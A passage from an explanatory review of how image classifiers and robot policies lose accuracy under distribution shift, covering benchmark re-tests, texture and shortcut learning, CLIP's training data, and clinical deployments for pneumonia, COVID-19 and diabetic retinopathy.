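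Salaudeen and colleagues used separate groups of models for the search and the final test, because a search like this could produce a meaningless subset that happens to suit the models used to find it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the effect. In photographs from a wildlife camera, the selected images tended to show partly hidden bobcats or infrared scenes, while the others showed animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. The size of the effect varied a lot, and in a dataset of sketches only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation. None of the datasets was an ImageNet variant, so these results do not contradict the linear trend for ImageNetV2, but an average over a whole test set is a poor guide for someone whose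 images resemble only part of it.

Rankings of robot policies can also change under shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 of these policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The original LIBERO benchmark has tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time. The new version adds 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as a different camera position, and 20 made while it is working, such as moving the target object. The changes made while the robot was working lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

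FastWAM had the second-highest success rate under normal conditions, and π0.5 the seventh:

| Policy | Normal conditions | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

π0.5 overtook FastWAM under both kinds of change, and FastWAM's success rate fell to 5.2% when the changes affected the camera images before the task began. The weakest policies stayed near the bottom, though, and LingBot-VA led both under normal conditions and under changes during the task. Most reversals were among policies whose normal scores are too close to 100% to separate them well. The comparison may favour π0.5 slightly, since the reviewers checked whether each altered task was valid by watching π0.5 attempt it.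 The final evaluation covered variants of only eight tasks.

### More recent scores

The large losses of 2019 are now history. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared a new network from Meta with its predecessor and with other leading networks. DINOv3 learned from a very large collection of images without captions or labels. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from billions of images paired with text. For each network, Siméoni and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are error scores and lower is better:

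| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PEcore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 81.1 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| ObjectNet | 66.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 24.1 | 19.6 | 30.0 | 22.7 |

The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, once 40 to 45 points, is about 10 for the three newest networks, though the comparison is rough because ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's classes. The gap on ImageNetV2 has shrunk much less, from about 11 points to between 7 and 8. The old trend line would predict part of that change, because the newer models are more accurate. For DINOv3, the line predicts 77.9% accuracy on ImageNetV2, which would make the model's effective robustness 3.5 points,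 but this prediction requires extending the line beyond the models used to fit it. A line through AlexNet and PNASNet on the probit scale predicts 79.4%, which would make the effective robustness only 2 points.

ImageNet accuracy is still a poor guide to the size of the gaps between models on other test sets. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet and by 12.6 on ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues also compared two ConvNeXt-L networks, one trained on labelled images and the other trained to imitate DINOv3. The network trained on labels scored slightly higher on ImageNet photographs with revised labels (89.6% against 88.9%) but much lower on ImageNet-R (58.4% against 81.3%).

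Newer comparisons include general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2026) tested several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ImageNet, its variants and other vision tasks. They found that none came close to the best specialised models on any task. The multimodal models they tested are now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

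### Are the test images still unfamiliar?

One objection to the recent scores is that they may not measure performance under shift, because networks now train on images collected from across the web, where blurred photographs, drawings and compressed files are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images in LAION-400M, a widely used training collection, that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A network may therefore do well on foggy images because it trained on many of them.

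Models trained on web images may already have seen common distortions such as fog. That is no problem for someone whose own images are foggy, but it matters if the score is meant to predict how a network will cope with conditions that nobody anticipated. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested 58 models. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people classified a sample of the images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each and 2 seconds to answer.

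The models scored much lower than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied more. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers, whereas people had usually done better in earlier studies of this kind. Familiarity with the test images is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the progress since 2019.

The comparison with people is limited because Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that are hard for human vision, and a different selection could have favoured the human observers. Low scores also do not prove that a distortion is unfamiliar to a network, since stickers that cover an object remove information even if the network has often seen stickers. As separate evidence of unfamiliarity, Li and colleagues report that their test set is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.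 But these distortions are still artificial, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### Label errors

The other objection is that wrong labels distort the scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, allowing more than one label per image. About 38% of the images needed several labels, and about 4% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

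The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and PaliGemma 2, the weakest model tested, gained 10.8 points. EVA-02, the strongest, went from 90.1% to 90.0%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On the 1,894 images where a single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's original labels, so this supports the earlier suspicion that it learned the dataset's labelling patterns.

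On new images with cleaner labels, such habits no longer raise a model's score, so some of its apparent loss under shift is a correction of an inflated starting score. The comparison of DINOv3 and PEcore fits this explanation. PEcore leads by 0.9 points on the original validation labels, by 0.2 on ImageNetV2, and not at all on a revised set of validation labels.

But label errors cannot explain the largest losses. The people who took the ObjectNet photographs knew which object they had been asked to photograph. The two ConvNeXt networks differed by 23 points on ImageNet-R, although their scores on revised labels were almost equal. The new labels are also imperfect. Annotators could see models' suggestions while they worked, and when they later reviewed images for which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer in about half of the single-label cases.

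### Does confidence warn of errors?

A loss of accuracy would be less dangerous if classifiers were less confident when they were likely to be wrong, because a doctor or an engineer could then check the uncertain cases. The usual measure of confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well this measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ViT-B/16, a common image network, scored 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet images and averaged 0.854 over 77 shifted conditions from ImageNet-C, -A and -R. Confidence remained informative under shift, but the wrong answer had the higher confidence in about one pair in seven.

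Shin and Kim also built a detector that checks whether an image's internal features are typical of the class the network predicted. Combined with confidence, it matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, though on average it raised the score for ViT-B/16 by less than 0.001. It cannot detect an error when the image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate confidence values. In the zoo example, the best classifier for the wild photographs is 99% confident when shape and background agree and 68% confident when they disagree. Its AUROC is 0.90 both in the wild and in the zoo, but in the zoo its average confidence is 84% and its accuracy is 50%. If its owner accepts only the answers with 99% confidence, 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong in the wild and 10% are wrong in the zoo. The owner would need labelled zoo photographs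 to discover this.

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail on datasets where an image attribute, such as the background, is strongly but misleadingly associated with the class. On groups of images without such a strong association, the same kinds of estimate ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The estimates are therefore least reliable when a classifier depends on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

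## Training experiments on the causes of the failures

Re-tests show how much accuracy a classifier loses under shift. Training experiments, which change one thing at a time, can help to show why.

One explanation for the failures is that the training data lack something, such as drawings or unusual viewpoints. If so, the same network would do well with better data, and engineers should collect more varied images. The other explanation is that the network lacks built-in structure, meaning assumptions that its designer fixes before training. In that case, engineers should change the network or, as in a hybrid, replace part of it with steps that do not depend on training data.

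### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the time, classify images by shape or by texture. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Networks and human volunteers assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% matched the shape for people and 22% for ResNet-50, one of the CNNs.

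To test whether the network's design caused its reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which a program had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting mostly preserves outlines, but the texture no longer indicates the class. With this training, the share of the network's choices that matched an image's shape rather than its texture rose from 22% to 81%.

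They also checked that repainting makes texture useless as a cue. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that only look at small patches of an image, so they cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10% on Stylized-ImageNet, while the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 93% and 79%. So texture alone is enough for fairly high accuracy on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 can learn shape when the training data require it.

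The network trained on repainted images was also more robust to most distortions, including kinds of noise absent from its training. However, its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both versions of ImageNet together raised accuracy to 74.6% and still lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3.

It is less clear that shape caused the gain in robustness. Repainting changes colours and edges as well as texture, and it exposes the network to a much greater variety of images. The network trained on repainted images did worse than the standard network only on blurred images. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the overall shape visible, so it should have favoured a network that recognised objects by their overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings taught the network to depend on sharp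 edges. The experiment also tested robustness with artificial distortions, which are a poor guide to natural shifts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) generalises the point about texture. Many rules can do well on held-out images from the training distribution, but the designer intended only some of them. Seemingly arbitrary details of training, such as the optimisation procedure, can make some rules easier to learn than others.

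### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In the earlier example of animals in the wild and in a zoo, a network that followed shape instead of background scored five points lower on the benchmark. Every well-trained network would therefore follow the background and fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. Sometimes several rules tie for the best score, and the training procedure picks one of them arbitrarily. If shape and background were each right 95% of the time in training, for example, a network could follow either one and score 95% in the wild. In the zoo it would score 95% if it followed shape and 50% if it followed background.

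To look for this in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, by varying only the final stage of training. The table gives average top-1 accuracies, with standard deviations across the copies in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

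| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 follow a bell curve, the best and worst should be about half a point apart on ordinary images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used the ordinary scores to pick the copy that does best on corrupted images.

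Underspecification of this sort explains little of the total loss in these figures. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, far more than any two copies are likely to differ, and the copies did almost equally badly on ObjectNet. But changing the seed may reveal only some of the rules that score equally well on the benchmark. Networks with the same benchmark score but different designs or training schedules could differ more than these copies do.

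D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies that differed only in the starting values for the final stage of training performed similarly on the standard test images, but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the results varied more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. In language models, the random seed also affected how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

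### CLIP and its training data

Years of work on training techniques had produced almost no effective robustness to natural shifts before OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. They learn to give similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and different outputs for a picture and another picture's caption. To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the one whose output is closest to the image's. CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, roughly half the usual loss.

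CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to separate these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause of the gain in effective robustness, because more data of the same kind only moves a network along the trend line. The training objective didn't explain the gain either, since networks trained on ImageNet with similar objectives had little or no effective robustness. They then tried more than a hundred wordings of the class descriptions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate overall, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

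The remaining possible causes were the captions and the images. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of networks on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same trend line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. The networks trained with captions had low accuracy (31.5% on ImageNet with the best choice of text), so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only with much more text. But starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy without adding any effective robustness.

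A second experiment removed nearly all the language but kept a more varied set of images, the roughly 15 million captioned Flickr images in YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet.

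Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. Captions already on the web help indirectly, by letting a network learn from images that nobody has sorted into classes by hand. But the experiments compare whole datasets, so they don't show which property of the web images matters.

### Removing drawings from web data

One possibility, as with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, is that the web images simply include the test conditions.

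Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets because its training data contains close matches to the test images. They started with about 200 million images from LAION and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using another CLIP model to measure similarity, and then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For ImageNet-Sketch this removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the remainder scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The trend line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

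This procedure could delete a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of other animals. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art, still made up at least 6.4% of the training images in the strictest version of the earlier experiment. This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only images classified with very high confidence. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photograph test sets.

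They then trained the same CLIP model on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were filtered out of the training data. The strict filter is unlikely to have caused this drop by making the photographs less varied in other ways, because replacing 13 million of those same photographs with renditions restored the accuracy (second row). The true accuracy after training on photographs alone may be slightly below 17.8%, because the filter let a few renditions through.

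The result overturns the more optimistic reading of the 2023 experiment, at least for drawings, but it does not apply to all of CLIP's gains. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web images. Something about web photographs, perhaps their variety, improves robustness on other photographs.

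Training on more photographs did not close the gap on drawings. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger datasets, though they tested only one fairly small network and one kind of shift. This result is a reason for caution about the high ImageNet-R scores of recent networks trained on web images.

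### Algorithms designed for new domains

If collecting the right images is difficult, a better training method might improve results with the images already available. Domain-generalisation algorithms use labelled images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects, to find patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers hope these patterns will also hold in a new domain that contributed no images to training.

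CORAL makes the averages and covariances of the network's internal features similar across the training domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training domain. Ordinary training minimises the total error on all the images together.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such algorithms with ordinary training on seven datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the hidden one. Every algorithm had the same network, the same data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

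Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The specialised algorithms ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%, and CORAL scored highest. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in the literature, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. If so, some of the gains in earlier papers may have come from comparing a new algorithm with a weak version of ordinary training.

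These averages come from settings that scored best on held-out images from the training domains. The choice of settings mattered a great deal on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading cue because its relation to the label changes between domains. With settings chosen from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using labelled images from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can learn to depend less on colour, but selecting settings on the training domains did not find the ones that achieve this. Someone without labels from the new domain could not have made the better choice.

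Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not rule out that later specialised algorithms could do better than the eight they tested. They also question whether some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably label a few cartoons.

### Data or built-in structure

The experiments with repainted photographs and with renditions support the data explanation, because new training images changed the outcome while the network's design stayed the same. Differences between standard designs seem to matter less. Fang and colleagues note that, in OpenAI's original experiments, neither the architecture nor the size of a CLIP model affected its robustness.

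But training data can remedy only shifts that somebody has anticipated. Engineers can add drawings to a training set because they know that drawings exist, and 57 million photographs were a poor substitute for them. In the tests by Geirhos and colleagues, human volunteers recognised silhouettes and edge drawings far more accurately than networks trained on photographs. The volunteers had presumably seen plenty of drawings before, which weakens this result as evidence for built-in structure.

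BagNets, which cannot relate distant parts of an image, fail on repainted photographs even after training on them. This shows that a network's structure can hurt its performance, but none of these studies produced a network whose design lets it recognise drawings well after training on photographs alone. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) aims to induce a preference for shape by altering max-pooling, the step in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Domain-generalisation algorithms also add assumptions, through the training objective instead of the architecture, and their results show that a plausible assumption may not improve performance.

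Measurements inside trained networks are compatible with both explanations, a lack of data and a lack of structure. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections carry a strong signal for each class, then measured how much these patterns differ between classes. For InceptionV3, an older image network, the average difference was 0.365 on ImageNet and 0.064 on the artistic images of ImageNet-R. The classes are therefore much less distinct inside the network on the artistic images.

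Either remedy could also fix underspecification. Extra images on which the tied rules disagree would break the tie, and so would a constraint that excludes the unwanted rules. D'Amour and colleagues call for constraints suited to each application, and point out that these need not lower the benchmark score, because the remaining rules score as well as the excluded ones. The fixed equations of a hybrid are an extreme constraint of this kind, since training cannot change them.

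## Image classifiers in hospitals, clinics and the field

When a hospital installs a classifier trained elsewhere, the patients, scanners, staff and labelling rules may all change at once, unlike in a training experiment. Records from such sites show how real combinations of shifts affect accuracy, and how a classifier affects the people who work with it.

### Datasets split by site

Researchers can imitate a move to a new site by grouping existing images by origin and holding some origins out of training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *WILDS*. One of them, the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17, has 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Another has 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023),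 the test sets contain 85,054 tissue images from one held-out hospital and 42,791 photographs from 48 held-out cameras.

On the tissue images, accuracy was 93.2% for the training hospitals and 70.3% for the new one; guessing would score 50%. On the wildlife photographs, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Macro F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that are correctly identified with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct, then averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

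A drop like this can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new site's images may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where densely packed plants are difficult to count whatever the training data. They therefore train a second network on a mixture that includes images from the new places, then test both networks on images from those places. For wheat, the second network scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the first network lost about 14 points because it was not trained on images from the new places. For the wildlife cameras, they instead relied on assigning cameras to training and test sets at random, which makes the two sets about equally hard on average. The tissue result depends on a single test hospital, so harder slides may explain some of its 23-point drop.

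Koh and colleagues also chose their datasets because the drops were large. They rejected several others in which a real shift barely reduced performance, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. Their figures therefore illustrate severe drops from a change of site rather than typical ones.

Algorithms designed for new domains did not help much here either. CORAL scored 59.5% on the new hospital's tissue, against 70.3% for ordinary training, and 32.8 on the new cameras, against 31.0. However, the tissue scores varied by 6 to 8 points between repeated runs. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that adapting a trained network to unlabelled images from the new site improved results on the tissue images but not on satellite photographs or microscope images of cells. It suggests this is because all the images from a new hospital differ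 from the old ones in the same way, while the other two test sets mix many different shifts.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on X-rays from patients outside the training set. The scores are AUROCs, here the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it:

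| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site did worse at the other large site. If the threshold is set so that the network catches 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai network correctly clears 43% of the X-rays without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, but only 18% at the NIH. In Indiana, neither network's drop in performance was statistically significant, but the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

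The highest score in the table, 0.931, is misleading because the network trained on both hospitals gained its advantage on the pooled images by telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from either hospital alone, it was about as good as the network trained there. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so roughly 92% of the pooled test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Consider pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, puts about 0.92 × 0.80 = 73% of these pairs in the right order. Another 25% or so are ties between images from the same hospital, which count half. This gives a score of about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for the rule.

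A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, because its style differs between hospitals. Removing the markers would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

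To find out whether differences in prevalence cause networks to use such clues, they built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. With equal prevalence at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With a prevalence of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals with the same imbalance, and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 at the two hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. The declines in Indiana could be chance, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the large gains at the two training hospitals clearly did not extend to Indiana.

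A network trained and used in a single hospital is still at risk from domain shift. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

The comparison between hospitals does not separate the effects of scanners, patients and labels. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, a program that read the radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of the apparent loss in performance between hospitals may therefore come from differences in what was counted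 as pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays by taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any visible difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to see what the networks learned. They used 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the NIH's 112,120 X-rays as negatives.

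The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources, but DeGrave and colleagues report that their performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones also caused a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

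They tested two other explanations. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, lost as much performance. The task itself might also have changed, since journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

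They then exchanged the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 random exchanges of equally large patches had a greater effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appear in the positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results come from individual images, so they show that the networks could depend heavily on markers and positioning, but not how often such cues determined the prediction.

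The networks had probably also learned some real signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It changed markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does.

Testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal shortcuts that also work there. For example, if men are more likely than women to test positive at both the original and the new hospital, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

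More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other cues, such as markers.

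### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, diagnosed real patients, unlike the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks in these studies. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, and nurses who photographed a patient's eyes could wait ten weeks for a specialist's reading. The system was meant to give an answer in ten minutes, and its accuracy had been above 90% in earlier tests.

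Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The main difficulty was that the system rejected images below a set quality. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that it rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses had to photograph dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

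Withholding a prediction is a reasonable response to unfamiliar data, and some of the theoretical guarantees under shift depend on it. In these clinics, it protected patients from unreliable diagnoses but led to extra journeys. An accuracy score on the accepted images would not have counted those journeys. The rejections also affected who took part. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would be a hardship. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images.

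### Retinopathy systems that kept their accuracy

The same system did well on the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), against 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease (its specificity), almost the same share as the specialists.

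A larger deployment in southern India, which had screened more than 600,000 people by 2025, gave similar results. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites, photographed between 2019 and 2023 with three makes of camera. US ophthalmologists graded the images. Measured against their grades, the system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so every patient with severe disease in a gradable image was sent to a specialist.

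Other systems have also worked across many sites. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes the trial that led US regulators to approve IDx-DR, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* a national evaluation in China. The results are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different stages of disease:

| System and country | Sites | Patients | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
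|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Thailand | 9 | 7,651 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Google, India | 45 | 4,537 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| IDx-DR, United States | 10 | 900 | More than mild | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| National system, China | Several | About 47,000 | Referable | 83.3% | 92.5% |

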